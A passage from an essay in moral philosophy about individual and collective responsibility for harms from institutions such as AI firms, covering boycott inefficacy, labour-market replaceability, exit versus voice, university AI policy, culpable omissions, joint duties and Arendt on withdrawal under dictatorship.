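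McMullen and Halteman (2018), in *Against Inefficacy Objections*, reply that a voter can read polls, but a shopper has nothing comparable. A shopper who knows that a supermarket throws meat away still doesn't know how close it is to changing its order. If an egg producer refills a warehouse only when it is nearly empty, the warehouse works like a large crate of the kind Kagan describes. If a shop wastes the same amount whatever its customers do, the waste doesn't absorb a drop in purchases. McMullen and Halteman agree that most ranchers carry on when prices fall, but a few are barely breaking even, and a small fall can push them out of business.

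Isaacs, Lerner and Russell (2022), in *Counting Your Chickens*, cite a market-wide estimate which implies that if Americans bought a million more chickens, spread across the country and over a week, farms would raise about 760,000 more. The expected effect of a million purchases is the sum of the effects of adding each in turn, so the average is 0.76 of a chicken. Some purchases may have a smaller effect than that, but they can't all. A shopper should therefore expect a purchase to have roughly the average effect, unless they have reason to think it is unusually ineffective. A shop employee who knows the ordering policy and the month's sales might have such a reason, but most customers don't.

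Budolfson is right that nobody can work out the effect of a purchase by arithmetic alone. But the measured response of the whole market is stronger evidence than his general doubts about slack, and for chicken that response is large. *Ethical Veganism and Free Riding* argues instead that attempts to show that individual vegans have an effect are unsuccessful or at best inconclusive.

It is also unclear how much Budolfson's conclusion would prove. A blog post, *When is inefficacy objectionable* (2020), argues that the best reasons for thinking one person's refusal pointless apply equally to a group's. The example of Richard's business partly supports this. If he usually sells 15,000 shirts, a thousand extra customers would not change how many he prints, so there is no effect for any of them to account for. But 3,001 extra customers would lead him to print 5,000 more, even though hardly any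 of them could have expected to make a difference, so the puzzle remains for a group of that size.

### How markets offset a refusal

Buying one less chicken reduces the number sold by less than one, because the price falls slightly and other people buy more. Similarly, when a worker withdraws from a labour market, wages rise slightly and attract others. The size of this offset depends on elasticities, which measure how strongly people respond to price changes.

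Let e_D be the percentage by which employers cut jobs when wages rise by 1 percent, and let e_S be the percentage by which other people offer more work. Suppose L people work in a trade and one of them withdraws, whatever the wage. Wages rise by a small proportion, x. Other people then fill e_S × x × L of a post, and employers abolish e_D × x × L. Together these must account for the one post that the worker left:

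(e_S × x × L) + (e_D × x × L) = 1

so x × L = 1/(e_D + e_S). Employment falls by the part that employers abolish:

fall in employment = e_D/(e_D + e_S)

With invented elasticities of 0.5 for demand and 2 for supply, employment falls by 0.5/2.5, or 0.2 of a worker, when one person withdraws. If the trade employs 10,000 people, wages rise by only 0.004 percent, but across 10,000 people that is enough to attract 0.8 of a replacement. These figures are averages, as with the butcher's crates, so four people come in for every five who withdraw.

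For a consumer, supply and demand swap roles. When someone stops buying a product, its price falls, other customers buy some of what that person would have bought, and producers stop making the rest. Output falls by e_S/(e_D + e_S), which with the same invented numbers is 2/2.5, or 0.8 of a unit. The consumer's refusal therefore has four times the effect of the worker's. In general, a refusal has the most effect when other people on the refuser's side of the market respond weakly to price and people on the other side respond strongly.

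These numbers are not estimates for the AI industry, and they would be different for scarce specialists. If few people can do a job and training takes years, a higher wage attracts hardly anyone at first. With a supply elasticity of 0.1 instead of 2, employment falls by 0.5/0.6, or about 0.83 of a worker. The formula also treats workers as interchangeable, but the next-best specialist may achieve much less.

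A firm determined to keep its specialists may pay almost anything for them, which makes e_D very small. If one leaves, the firm hires a replacement from a rival, and total employment barely falls, though the search takes time and money. Over several years, high salaries also persuade more students to train, so the engineer's resignation probably had more effect in the first months than it would over a decade. If the engineer went straight to another AI firm to do the same kind of work, the formula doesn't apply, because nobody has left the trade.

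### Replaceability and careers

In *Replaceability, career choice, and making a difference*, the philosopher William MacAskill (2014) compares working for a charity with taking a well-paid job and giving away much of the salary. He favours the second in many cases, partly because of who would otherwise fill each job. If one applicant turns down a charity job, the charity will usually hire another who is nearly as good, whereas the person who would otherwise have taken the well-paid job would probably not have donated the salary. A high earner may also be able to pay for several charity workers. And because we are uncertain which causes are best, it is useful that money can be moved between causes more easily than a career can.

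MacAskill extends the argument to morally controversial careers. If somebody else would do the harm anyway, a person who takes the job adds little harm but does add their donations. This is the weapons scientist's defence with donations included. MacAskill considers objections based on harm and on integrity, but maintains that making a difference is often the most important ethical consideration in choosing a career.

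A critical post on the Oxford Uehiro Centre's practical ethics blog quotes a man named Allen, who says he worked on Wall Street for more than 30 years. Allen asks how much everyone in mortgage securitization would have to give to charity to undo the harm they caused, and his answer is more than they ever made. This shows what happens if everyone reasons as MacAskill recommends and each is wrong about being replaceable. It is an incomplete argument against MacAskill, though, because a total for the whole industry doesn't show how much one banker added to it. The post also observes that donors can feel wholly responsible for the good they do but only partly responsible for the harm, which is a reason for them to distrust how they weigh the two.

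*Which ethical careers make a difference?* (Todd, 2012) criticises the simple approach of comparing a person with whoever would replace them, because the replacement also leaves a job, which someone else fills, and so on down a chain. If an engineer resigns from an AI firm and a university researcher takes the job, the university may lose a teacher, or hire one from a company that then goes without. The effect of the resignation is the sum of all these changes, and most of it may occur outside the firm.

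MacAskill and Benjamin Todd founded the careers advice organisation 80,000 Hours, which later became more cautious about the idea. Its *'Replaceability' isn't as important as you might think (or we've suggested)* (2015) advises people who fit a job well to assume that they are probably not especially replaceable. It advises that anyone confident that replaceability leaves them with little impact should have done a much more detailed analysis, like the one the organisation did for doctors. It also suggests asking the employer what they would do if they couldn't hire you. The engineer could have asked the managers much the same question before resigning, and their answer would have been better evidence than a slogan about someone else doing the job.

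### Selling shares or voting them

Investors can also refuse, by selling their shares in a harmful company. *Exit versus Voice* (2022), by the economists Eleonora Broccardo, Oliver Hart and Luigi Zingales, uses a formal model to compare selling shares and boycotting products with keeping the shares and voting. The terms "exit" and "voice" come from Hirschman, who had no formal model of this kind.

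In their model, companies can choose clean production, which costs more, or dirty production, which harms other people. Some people are selfish, while others are socially responsible, meaning they give some weight to the welfare of those their decisions affect. Investors spread their money over many companies, so none of them has much at stake in any one company. Shareholders can vote on how a company produces, and each votes as though that vote will decide the matter.

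When responsible investors sell their shares, the price falls and selfish investors buy them at a discount. Similarly, when responsible customers stop buying a product, it gets cheaper and others buy more. This pressure may still lead some companies to become clean, but generally fewer than would be best for society.

When a shareholder votes instead of selling, other investors can't offset his choice by buying his shares. Suppose a company has 1,000 equal shareholders, and clean production would cost it $1 million but spare outsiders $3 million of harm. Each shareholder would lose $1,000. A shareholder who gives other people's interests only 1 percent of the weight of his own values the avoided harm at $30,000. He values the total loss to shareholders at about $11,000, made up of his own $1,000 and just under $10,000 for the others, so he votes for clean production. Even slight concern for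 others is enough because his personal loss is so small. "Exit versus Voice" concludes that if most investors are socially responsible, voting produces the best outcome for society, while exit does so only if everyone is significantly responsible. If most investors are purely selfish, exit works better than voting, but neither generally achieves the best outcome.

The result applies only where investors can win a vote. A founder who controls most of the votes can ignore the other shareholders, and a company need not give its customers or the public a vote. The teacher and the bus driver may own shares only through a pension fund, whose managers vote on their behalf. An employee with a small block of shares can vote, but in a large company that vote is very unlikely to be decisive, the same problem Budolfson's voter faced. The model avoids this problem by assuming that shareholders vote as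 if they were decisive, so it is better evidence about what a large group of investors should do than about what one of them can achieve by staying.

### Universities and generative AI

In *Rethinking the Ethics of GenAI in Higher Education* (2025), the philosopher Karl de Fine Licht asks whether a single university should ban or heavily restrict its students' use of generative AI. Critics cite the energy and water that the systems consume, the risk to students' privacy, and the workers in countries such as Kenya who have viewed traumatic material for as little as $1.50 an hour to help companies refine their models. De Fine Licht separates arguments that a university's policy affects such harms from arguments that the university should not take part in them, whether or not its policy affects them. He holds that neither kind justifies heavy restrictions.

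He points out that companies train general-purpose models for everyone, and would do so whether or not one university's students used them. He says training GPT-4 took as much energy as 2,000 American households use in a year, out of about 145 million in the country. Students' use might affect water consumption, but if the university banned the tools, students might just use them in secret. He thinks other universities might copy a lenient policy, but mainly if it came from one as prestigious as Harvard or MIT.

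De Fine Licht is persuasive about training, at least in the short run, because training a model takes the same energy however many students use it. But companies decide how much to spend on new models partly by how much people use the old ones, so students' use may affect later training. His comparison with American homes is less persuasive, because GPT-4 dates from 2023 and using even a small share of a country's energy can do a lot of harm. He responds to Parfit's point about imperceptible harms by saying that one university's contribution to climate change is effectively zero, but Glover's bandits could make the same argument about each bean they steal. The relevant question is whether the harm from a student's use, however small, outweighs the benefit. De Fine Licht comes closer to answering it when he cites a finding that AI can produce text with far lower emissions than a human doing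 the same task, but this supports his argument only if the human's emissions actually fall.

He does allow that universities acting together could put real pressure on AI companies, which want them as customers and recruit their graduates. He infers that universities plausibly have a duty to work against exploitation, even if they have no duty to ban the tools.

De Fine Licht makes several replies to the arguments from participation, including Kutz's principle. One is that AI doesn't require exploitation, since companies could pay fair wages and some are trying to improve. This is true, but it doesn't excuse a university that buys from a company that currently mistreats its workers. Carla's dress could also have been made without slave labour, but that didn't excuse her, because she knew that slaves had made it. The reply works better for tools whose makers have reformed. De Fine Licht adds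 that developers can build academic tools on freely available models, at a greater distance from the original wrong.

Another reply is that universities can use AI responsibly while pressing for better conditions. That may justify taking part, much as the aid agencies could justify staying in the Rwandan refugee camps, but it doesn't show that the university takes no part. De Fine Licht also concedes that many universities would probably fall short of what he asks of them.

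His most ambitious reply is that the argument for banning chatbots leads to an absurd conclusion. Computers contain minerals whose extraction often involves pollution and exploitation. If participation in such harms is a strong reason to ban chatbots, it is also a strong reason to ban computers, and a university could hardly function without them.

This doesn't refute the argument from participation. De Fine Licht states the case for restriction in terms of *pro tanto* reasons, which count in favour of something but can be outweighed. Having such a reason to avoid computers isn't absurd. A university keeps them because it has much stronger reasons to, and it may not have equally strong reasons to let students use chatbots for every essay. The conclusion would be absurd only if participation in a wrong were always forbidden, which Lepora and Goodin, for example, reject.

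De Fine Licht also says that a university may have strong reasons both for and against a ban, which could put its students at a disadvantage, especially the most vulnerable. This argument is stronger, because even a good reason not to take part may not justify imposing that decision on thousands of students. But the schoolteacher who refuses to use AI imposes the decision on nobody else, and gives up only some convenience and perhaps some free evenings. Unless the pupils' lessons suffer, even a modest reason may be enough to justify refusing.

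## Responsibility for letting something happen

Even if the teacher is right to refuse to use AI, they may be at fault for doing nothing else about it. Refusing keeps a person from contributing to a harm, but people also blame one another for letting harm happen. They would blame a lifeguard who watched a swimmer drown, for example, even though the lifeguard did not put the swimmer in danger.

An omission occurs when a person doesn't do something they could have done. Most omissions are innocent, since at any moment there are countless things a person could be doing and isn't. It is hard to say which omissions are culpable, and whether an outsider's inaction towards a harmful institution ever is.

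### Washing one's hands

In *On the Duty of Civil Disobedience* (1849), the American writer Henry David Thoreau says that people have no general duty to devote themselves to ending wrongs, even enormous ones, and may properly have other concerns. But he thinks they must first make sure that they aren't pursuing those concerns while sitting on someone else's shoulders. Everyone, in his view, has a duty to "wash his hands" of a wrong and give it no practical support.

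Thoreau refused to pay his poll tax for six years because he would not give his allegiance to a government that upheld slavery and had invaded Mexico. He spent one night in jail for it, until somebody else paid the tax. He kept paying the highway tax because he wanted to be a good neighbour.

Thoreau also scorns neighbours who oppose slavery but "sit down with their hands in their pockets". He objects that they still support the state, which is consistent with letting people attend to other things. Some boast that they would refuse to march to Mexico, while their money pays for a substitute. Thoreau thinks someone who had really withdrawn support would owe nothing more, and writes that he is "not responsible for the successful working of the machinery of society".

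Thoreau could be relaxed about responsibility for letting a wrong happen partly because he expected withdrawal to work. He thought that if even one honest man in Massachusetts broke with the government and went to jail for it, slavery in America would end. Ending slavery took a civil war, which leaves open what people owe when they have withdrawn from a wrong and it continues.

The Roman statesman Cicero is much stricter in *De Officiis* (*On Duties*, 44 BCE). He describes two kinds of injustice, injuring people and failing to protect them from injury when one could. He considers someone who fails to protect others as much at fault as someone who deserts parents, friends or country. *Harper's* published a translation of the central passage as *Cicero on the Duty to Stand Against Injustice* (2007).

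A little later he applies this to philosophers. Plato had thought them just because they are absorbed in the search for truth and care nothing for the things other people fight over. Cicero answers that even if they harm nobody, they commit the other kind of injustice, because their studies lead them to abandon people they ought to defend. He says much the same of those who mind their own business and claim to harm nobody. He also says that some people fail to protect others because they are lazy or want to avoid enemies, trouble or expense.

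Cicero's philosophers would satisfy Thoreau, provided they gave no support to anyone's wrongdoing. Cicero compares failing to prevent injustice to deserting one's parents, but children owe their parents protection because of a particular tie, and most victims of injustice are strangers. When he speaks of people the philosophers *ought* to defend, he assumes the duty that Thoreau denies.

Plato was less satisfied with withdrawal than Cicero suggests. In the *Republic*, Socrates compares a philosopher in a corrupt city to someone sheltering behind a wall from a storm of dust and sleet, content to get through life without doing wrong. Adeimantus says this would be no small achievement, and Socrates replies that it would not be the greatest either, since the philosopher could do more in a better city. Earlier in the dialogue, Socrates warns that the penalty for good people who decline to rule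 is to be ruled by someone worse. That gives them a reason to take part, though one based more on self-interest than on duty.

Seneca, a Roman philosopher, defends retirement in *De Otio* (*On Leisure*) by arguing that everyone belongs to both the state they were born in and the community of all human beings, so someone who gives up on a hopelessly corrupt state can still serve the larger community through study. This defence covers only people whose retirement is useful to others in some way. In book 18 of the *Analects*, the record of Confucius's teaching, a hermit at his plough tells one of the disciples that the whole world is in disorder and nobody can change it. Confucius agrees that the world is in disorder but does not accept this as a reason to leave. He answers that he cannot live among birds and beasts, and that if the world were in good order he would not be trying to change it.

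### When an omission is culpable

A person is to blame for failing to prevent a harm only if they had a duty to prevent it, were able to, knew or should have known about it, and could have acted without unreasonable sacrifice.

The first condition is needed because otherwise everyone would be to blame for almost everything. Petersson (2007), in *Collective Omissions and Responsibility*, imagines a person who dies under a girder. Any two people could have saved the victim by lifting it, so in purely causal terms every pair that didn't is equally involved in the death. Yet we would blame only people who could have helped and knowingly chose not to. A duty to help may come from a role, from a promise or from having created the danger. Many philosophers also accept a general duty to rescue a stranger from grave danger when it is easy to do. The driver's job brings a duty to stop the bus if a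 passenger collapses, but no comparable duty to people whom an AI product harms. The driver owes them at most the general duty to help and whatever a citizen owes.

The driver cannot stop a firm from releasing a model, but can vote, write to a representative and go to union meetings. It would therefore be unfair to blame the driver for failing to prevent what AI does to society, though it could be fair to blame them for neglecting one of these smaller steps.

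As with the burst pipe, ignorance excuses only someone who had no fair chance of knowing. The driver has probably heard that AI is changing society, but that is too vague for anyone to work out what to prevent.

How much a person would lose by helping also matters, although Cicero is right that people exaggerate it. Someone who would lose their job often has a good excuse for leaving another person in serious trouble, but having to give up an evening rarely justifies it.

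All four conditions can hold for someone outside the industry. Suppose the bus company installs an AI system that watches drivers through a camera, and it wrongly reports that a colleague fell asleep at the wheel. The driver was on that bus, saw that the colleague was awake, and knows that managers will hold a dismissal hearing after Thursday's shift. Speaking up would take half an hour and carry no risk. If the driver goes home instead because it is raining, the colleague has good reason to be angry, even though the driver has never used a chatbot or worked for an AI firm.

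### Doing harm and allowing it

Cicero treats doing harm and allowing it as almost equally unjust, but most people think doing harm is worse. Kamm (2024) discusses a case called Transplant, in which a surgeon could save five patients by killing one person and using that person's organs. Hardly anyone thinks the surgeon may do this. If letting someone die were as bad as killing someone, letting five die would be worse than killing one, and it would be hard to explain why the surgeon must not kill the one.

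Philosophers dispute how much the distinction explains. In a 2008 paper that Kamm examines, Judith Thomson used it to argue that a bystander should not turn a runaway trolley away from five people and onto one. Her reasoning was that the bystander would kill the one by turning the trolley, but would only let the five die by doing nothing. Thomson had earlier thought turning the trolley was permissible, and Kamm tries to defend that view.

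James Rachels argued in 1975 that the distinction between killing and letting die has no importance in itself. In his example, Smith drowns his young cousin in the bath for an inheritance. Jones goes in to do the same, but the child slips, hits his head and drowns while Jones watches, ready to push him under if necessary. Jones seems no better than Smith. A common reply is that one pair of cases cannot show that the distinction never matters, particularly when both men are murderous and Jones could have saved the child with no effort. That reply is fair, but the example does show that letting someone die can be as bad as killing them.

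The distinction between causing harm and letting it happen probably matters most for how much a person must give up. Thoreau says that if he has unjustly taken a plank from a drowning man, he must give it back even if he then drowns himself. Few people would demand that of someone who got the plank honestly. Similarly, an engineer whose work is injuring people may have to give up a good salary to stop, though nobody could ask every bystander to give up a salary to stop the engineer. This supports Thoreau's view that people should first get off other people's shoulders, but not his further claim that they need do nothing else.

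The engineer who resigned also can't treat everything the firm does afterwards as something they merely allowed. If the engineer knowingly left a dangerous fault in a model, the harm it later causes is part of what the engineer did, just as the explosion of the delayed bomb is part of what the airman did.

### Powerless alone, able together

Hardly anyone can change a large institution alone, so the ability condition seems to excuse almost everyone from responsibility for what such institutions do. But people who are powerless separately may be able to act together. *Joint Moral Duties* (Schwenkenbecher 2014) describes a real accident in 2011 in which a motorcyclist lay trapped under a burning car. The passers-by who first tried to lift the car were too few, but eventually eight people lifted it together and saved him.

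Suppose ten people had been standing there, it took at least eight to lift the car, and nobody moved. Each could truthfully say, "I couldn't have lifted it." If people have no duty to do what they cannot do alone, then none of the ten had a duty to save the motorcyclist, even though together they easily could have.

The philosopher Virginia Held discussed this problem in a 1970 article about "random collections", her term for sets of people with no organisation or agreed way of making decisions. In her main example, passengers on a subway train watch one person beat another, and two or more of them could overpower the attacker without being seriously hurt. Held concluded that we would hold the random collection responsible "for its failure to act as a group". Every member would be responsible too, though perhaps in different proportions. She thought that in some other cases the members are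 responsible only for failing to organise themselves.

Schmid (2016), in *Collective Responsibilities of Random Collections*, objects that this can be unfair to someone who tried. If one of the ten people by the car runs from one onlooker to the next, begging for help, and the others look away, the ten have still failed to act together, but the one who begged deserves no share of the blame. Schmid proposes that the failure belongs to everyone who was jointly aware of what was happening, but that responsibility for it passes to those who refused.

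It would also be a mistake to divide the blame among the other nine as though the total were fixed. Radenovic (2024) makes this criticism of a later article in which Held describes responsibility as "distributed" among people who watch someone drown. If onlookers split the blame, each would be less guilty in a larger crowd.

The philosopher Stephanie Collins starts from the premise that only an agent can have a duty to act. Ten strangers with no way of making decisions as a group are not an agent, so they cannot have a collective duty to lift the car. In *Collectives' Duties and Collectivisation Duties* (2013), Collins argues that the individuals instead have duties to take steps towards forming a group that can act, such as shouting for help, agreeing who stands where and letting someone count to three. Once the group exists, it has the duty to do what its members could not do alone.

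Collins later made room for looser kinds of cooperation. *The Tripartite Model* (2019), the first chapter of her book on group duties, divides groups into three kinds:

- A **collective** has a procedure for making decisions and can take moral considerations into account. States and companies are collectives, and so are three friends at the beach who talk until they agree on lunch.
- A **coalition** has no such procedure, but its members openly share a goal and are disposed to work with one another towards it. Environmentalists are an example.
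- A **combination** is any other set of agents.

Among groups, only collectives have duties of their own. Members of coalitions and combinations may have "coordination duties", which require each member to act in response to the others with the outcome in mind. Collins argues in *Beyond Individualism* that people also have duties to signal their willingness to coordinate when they could do more good together than the total they could do separately.

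A member of a combination should ask what their own act will achieve, given what the others are likely to do. A member of a coalition can presume that the others will do their parts, and so can ask which pattern of actions would be best and do their own part in it. A teacher who learns that six colleagues also object to letting a chatbot mark essays is probably in a coalition with them. The bus driver and the other people who might be worried about AI are only a combination, and Collins expects coordination duties to achieve less in that case.

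Schwenkenbecher thinks the onlookers have more than individual duties to take steps. If each had a duty only to contribute, nobody would have a duty to save the motorcyclist, and nobody could be guilty of failing to save him. On her account, the ten jointly hold one duty, to lift the car, and this gives each of them a duty to do a part of the lifting. She extends the principle that people ought to do only what they can do, so that several people jointly ought to do something only if they jointly can.

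This gives each of the ten a conditional duty. A person who has good reason to think the group has a joint duty must help, unless there is also good reason to think that too few others will join in or that enough already have. Someone who walks away while only five people are at the car has done wrong, even if others arrive later and lift it. Someone who begged everyone for help and got none has done nothing wrong. This account explains Schmid's case more simply than transferring responsibility from one person to another does.

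Collins rejects the idea that people can jointly hold a single duty. She could say that the onlookers are gravely to blame for not taking steps that would have saved a life, without adding that they also broke a duty to save it. Schwenkenbecher better explains why they had to take those steps. But both would give someone at the roadside nearly the same advice, which is to find out who else will help, offer to join in, and lift if there are enough people.

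Schwenkenbecher's account implies that people who leave an institution may be to blame for what those who stay can no longer do. It uses the term "strict joint necessity" for cases where a task has just enough people and fails if any one of them drops out. Suppose lifting a car takes eight people, and two of a group of ten have already gone. If one more walks away, the other seven can no longer lift the car and no longer have a duty to, and the person who walked away is to blame for the failure. Now suppose an AI firm must hold a safety review before a release if eight members of staff ask for one, and exactly eight are willing. If one of them resigns in disgust the day before, the firm can skip the review. The person who resigned has stopped contributing to the release but has also taken away the others' means of delaying it.

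Neither theory extends easily to society as a whole. Schwenkenbecher requires a concrete aim, an identifiable group, a fairly obvious task for each person, a good chance of success and no disproportionate sacrifice. People in different cities who have never heard of one another seldom meet these conditions. She denies that the citizens of rich countries can have a joint duty of assistance to solve complex, large-scale problems, though she allows that they may have duties on other grounds. "Make AI good for society" is not a concrete aim, and nobody could tell the bus driver what part to play in it. But a group's ability to act together can grow. If the driver's union proposes to negotiate over the camera system and needs half its members to back it, the aim is clear, the driver's part takes two minutes, and the union has a list of its members.

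### Demands and fair shares

AI is only one of many problems worth campaigning about, so duties to help and to organise could take over a person's life. Schwenkenbecher limits the demand by drawing on Robert Goodin, who holds that morality can ask for greater sacrifices when more is at stake, but can never ask people to sacrifice something of disproportionate moral worth. She would weigh each helper's loss separately against the good that the group can do. If all ten people by the car would scorch their hands, each should weigh only their own injury against the motorcyclist's life, not the total for all ten.

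That works for a single emergency but not for a long series of appeals, each of which takes only an evening. Any sensible limit must also count what a person has already given. Thoreau's remark that a man has "not every thing to do, but something" suggests a reasonable compromise. People should do something about some wrongs but be largely free to choose which, a standard more demanding than Thoreau's own. A teacher who spends Saturdays at a food bank need not campaign against AI as well. But this freedom wouldn't excuse the bus driver from the colleague's hearing, because the driver was the one who saw what happened.

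Another objection draws on the philosophers Liam Murphy and David Miller, who argue that nobody has to do more than their fair share just because others refuse to do theirs. Suppose ten people could lift a car off a trapped motorcyclist who will otherwise burn. If all ten lifted, each would carry a tenth of the weight. If two leave, each of the remaining eight must carry an eighth, or 25 percent more. Read strictly, the fair-shares view would let the eight refuse the extra weight and leave the motorcyclist to burn, which is very hard to accept.

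*Slack Taking and Burden Dumping* accepts that the objection is partly right. The eight must take up the slack, but the two who left have treated them unfairly, and so have wronged them as well as the motorcyclist. In *Filling Collective Duty Gaps* (2017), Collins draws on the philosopher Anja Karnein to make the related point that what helpers owe one another is separate from what they owe the victim. Unfairness among helpers can matter more if the extra burden is ruinous or the harm is slight, but it doesn't generally cancel the victim's claim.

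Miller's own example is more persuasive. If Bert steals Anne's money and runs away, it would be bizarre to make Charles repay her. But repaying a theft differs from helping someone in need. If the theft leaves Anne with nothing to eat tonight, Charles may well owe her dinner, while Bert still owes her the money. Likewise, if an AI firm injures someone and refuses to pay compensation, the bus driver does not have to pay it instead, but may still owe the injured person ordinary help.

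Collins also denies that being able to pay is enough to create a debt. In 1979, an Air New Zealand jet crashed into Mount Erebus in Antarctica, killing 257 people, and a royal commission chiefly blamed the airline's administrative procedures. Collins argues that Qantas, a rival airline, would not have owed the victims' families support even if it had been far richer and had gained customers from the crash. She argues instead that people who have committed themselves to one another to pursue a permissible goal should share the cost of putting harm right when someone's reasonable pursuit of that goal causes it and no individual's wrongdoing or harmful action can account for it.

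The engineer, who shared a project with colleagues for years, could therefore have some duty to help repair the harm it did, even if nobody there acted wrongly. The driver and the teacher exchanged no such commitments with anyone at the firm. But Collins thinks a commitment can arise without a formal promise, for instance when people express solidarity with a cause, and that it brings a duty of mutual support. In her example, two people commit to each other to cut their emissions. If one takes up cycling and gets a puncture, the other should help mend it. Similarly, if the teacher and six colleagues pledge to keep marking essays by hand and one falls behind in exam week, the others should mark some of that person's essays.

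## Withdrawing from public life: Arendt and Jaspers

A duty to organise makes sense only where people can organise. The Nazis took control of every public body in Germany, down to the sports clubs, and persecuted anyone who opposed them. Some Germans who would not serve the regime and could not overthrow it withdrew from public life. After the war, many of those who had stayed in their posts called this the easy and irresponsible choice.

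Hannah Arendt defended the people who withdrew from public life. She had fled Germany in 1933 and later reported on the Jerusalem trial of Adolf Eichmann, the SS officer who organised the deportation of Jews to the death camps. Her book on the trial caused a furious controversy, and she responded in 1964 with the essay *Personal Responsibility Under Dictatorship* (reprinted in the *Montréal Review* in 2023). In 1968, she described a kind of responsibility that withdrawal does not end.

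### Staying to prevent worse

Arendt maintains that "only those who withdrew from public life altogether" escaped legal and moral responsibility for the regime's crimes. The regime required anyone with a job of public significance, including judges, schoolteachers, actors and sports journalists, to openly accept its principles. She therefore argues that people supported the regime by doing these jobs, whether or not they had joined the Party. Guilt depends on what each person did, so a sports journalist was less guilty than a camp guard, but in her view the journalist still bore some responsibility.

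Many who had kept their posts replied that they had stayed to prevent worse. They said that only insiders could soften an order or save a few people, and that those who left had cared only about their own souls. Arendt grants that this argument would have made political sense if the insiders had overthrown Hitler, or at least tried to early on, because only insiders can bring down a totalitarian government unless it is defeated in war. But the people who argued this way were seldom the conspirators. Most were civil servants who had worked for the republic before Hitler, then Hitler, then the democratic government that followed, each of which had needed their expertise.

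Some insiders used their positions to help the regime's victims. In a passage reproduced in *Eichmann in Jerusalem & Responsibility and Judgement*, a web page of extracts from her work, Arendt tells the story of Anton Schmidt, a German army sergeant in Poland. For five months, Schmidt gave Jewish partisans forged papers and military trucks without taking money. The army arrested and executed him in March 1942. Arendt admired him greatly, but his case is hard to reconcile with her rule that only withdrawal kept a person out of the regime's crimes, because he could not have supplied trucks if he had retired to the country. His case suggests that a better test for people who say they stayed to help is to ask whom they helped and what they risked.

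### The cog and the court

Other defendants in the post-war trials said they had been mere cogs in a machine and that somebody else would have done the same job. Arendt accepts this as a description of how a bureaucracy works. An office must be able to replace any of its staff to keep running. She even agrees with Hitler's remark that he was the only irreplaceable man in Germany.

A court, however, tries a person for what that person did. If a defendant answers that the system did it, Arendt writes, the court will ask why "did you become a cog or continue to be a cog". This question is about the decision to take or keep the job, rather than about an individual order. An official may have had little choice about signing a particular deportation list, but more choice about whether to keep working in the office that drew up such lists.

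Arendt still considers the system as a mitigating circumstance, much as a judge might consider a thief's poverty. An official whom the regime would have shot for leaving has a stronger case for leniency than one who would have missed a promotion. But she thinks even a threat to one's life can only excuse a crime, not justify it.

Arendt's answer does not address the argument by Glover's weapons scientist that refusing would not improve the outcome. Like Kutz, she thinks people are responsible for what they take part in, regardless of how much difference they make. This will not convince someone who judges acts only by their results.

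### The lesser evil

Officials who had stayed to prevent something worse also argued that a responsible person facing only bad options chooses the least bad one. Someone who refuses to choose, they said, merely leaves the decision to others.

Arendt objects that people who choose the lesser evil "forget very quickly that they chose evil". She also thinks the Nazis deliberately used lesser-evil reasoning to accustom officials and the public to evil. They introduced their measures against Jews gradually, and at each stage people cooperated on the grounds that refusing would make things worse, until nothing worse was possible.

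Suppose an official signs ten measures, one after another, that each do 10 units of harm, because each time the Party threatens to impose one that would do 15. The official can claim to have prevented 50 units of harm, but the signed measures have done 100. The claim to have prevented any harm fails if the Party was bluffing, or if it could not have introduced the second measure without officials who had grown used to the first. The official never compared the tenth measure with life before the first, and might have refused to go that far in a single step.

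Arendt goes further and cites with approval a Talmudic rule that a community told to hand over one man to save the rest must refuse. Her history supports only the weaker conclusion that there is good reason to distrust the lesser-evil argument when the people using it want to keep their jobs and when whoever makes the threat also decides what happens next. By contrast, the aid agencies in the Rwandan refugee camps, which Lepora and Goodin discuss, could count the people they fed and could leave when they chose. Whether a good person must sometimes do wrong in politics is a larger dispute, which philosophers call the problem of dirty hands.

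### Powerlessness and obedience

Even if the people who withdrew were the only innocent ones, they might still have been irresponsible, because they did nothing to stop the regime. Arendt answers that being responsible for public affairs requires at least a little political power, and that people have none in extreme situations, so "impotence or complete powerlessness" is a valid excuse. She adds that admitting powerlessness takes honesty, and that those who admit it avoid living by illusions. The officials who thought they were restraining Hitler had not admitted to themselves that they were powerless.

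Arendt says that those who withdrew had asked themselves whether they could live in peace with themselves after doing certain things, and had concluded that they couldn't. In her summary, they would not murder because they did not want to spend their lives with a murderer, meaning themselves. She doesn't claim that they were trying to improve the world.

But if many people had refused, they could have had a large effect. Arendt thinks adults support a government rather than obey it. Children obey because they are helpless without their parents, whereas a ruler is helpless without the people who carry out his orders. She would therefore ask former officials "Why did you support?" instead of "Why did you obey?" If enough people withdrew their support, a government could fall without armed rebellion.

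Arendt's two claims seem to conflict. If Germans could have brought down the regime by refusing together, they were not powerless. The conflict disappears if powerlessness comes from isolation, as Arendt says in her later essay. A clerk in 1941 could not safely ask colleagues whether they would refuse too, whereas the ten strangers beside the burning car in the last section could call out to one another.

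Arendt's conduct in 1933 shows that she did not regard withdrawal as the best choice while she had other options. Herzog recounts that she helped a Zionist organisation, was under arrest for a time, lied to the Gestapo to protect it, and then crossed the border illegally. In 1964 she said it gave her some satisfaction that she was at least not "innocent".

### A membership nobody can resign

Arendt took up the other side of the question in 1968 in *Collective Responsibility*, a reply to the philosopher Joel Feinberg. The essay appears in *Responsabilidad y Juicio*, the Spanish edition of her collected writings on responsibility and judgment. She separates political responsibility from personal guilt and gives two conditions for political responsibility. A person must be answerable for something they did not do, and the reason must be their membership in a group that they cannot dissolve by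 choice, unlike a business partnership, which a partner can end at any time.

These conditions exclude some cases that might seem collective. If a thousand good swimmers lie on a beach and let a man drown, Arendt sees no collective responsibility, because the swimmers are not a group in the relevant sense. Each is guilty to some degree of failing to help. Bank robbers don't qualify either, since each took part in the robbery. Political responsibility concerns what a community has done in its members' name, including what it did before they were born.

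According to Arendt, people can escape this political responsibility only by leaving their community. But everyone has to belong to some community, so a person who emigrates exchanges one set of political responsibilities for another. The only people who have none are refugees and the stateless, whom no country recognises as its own. Arendt considers them completely innocent in this sense, but thinks their innocence leaves them far worse off than responsibility leaves other people.

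The engineer's job at the AI firm was like the business partnership, and resigning ended that tie. But the engineer is still a citizen of a state that allows the firm to operate, writes the rules it must follow and may buy its products. The teacher and the bus driver have the same tie to that state.

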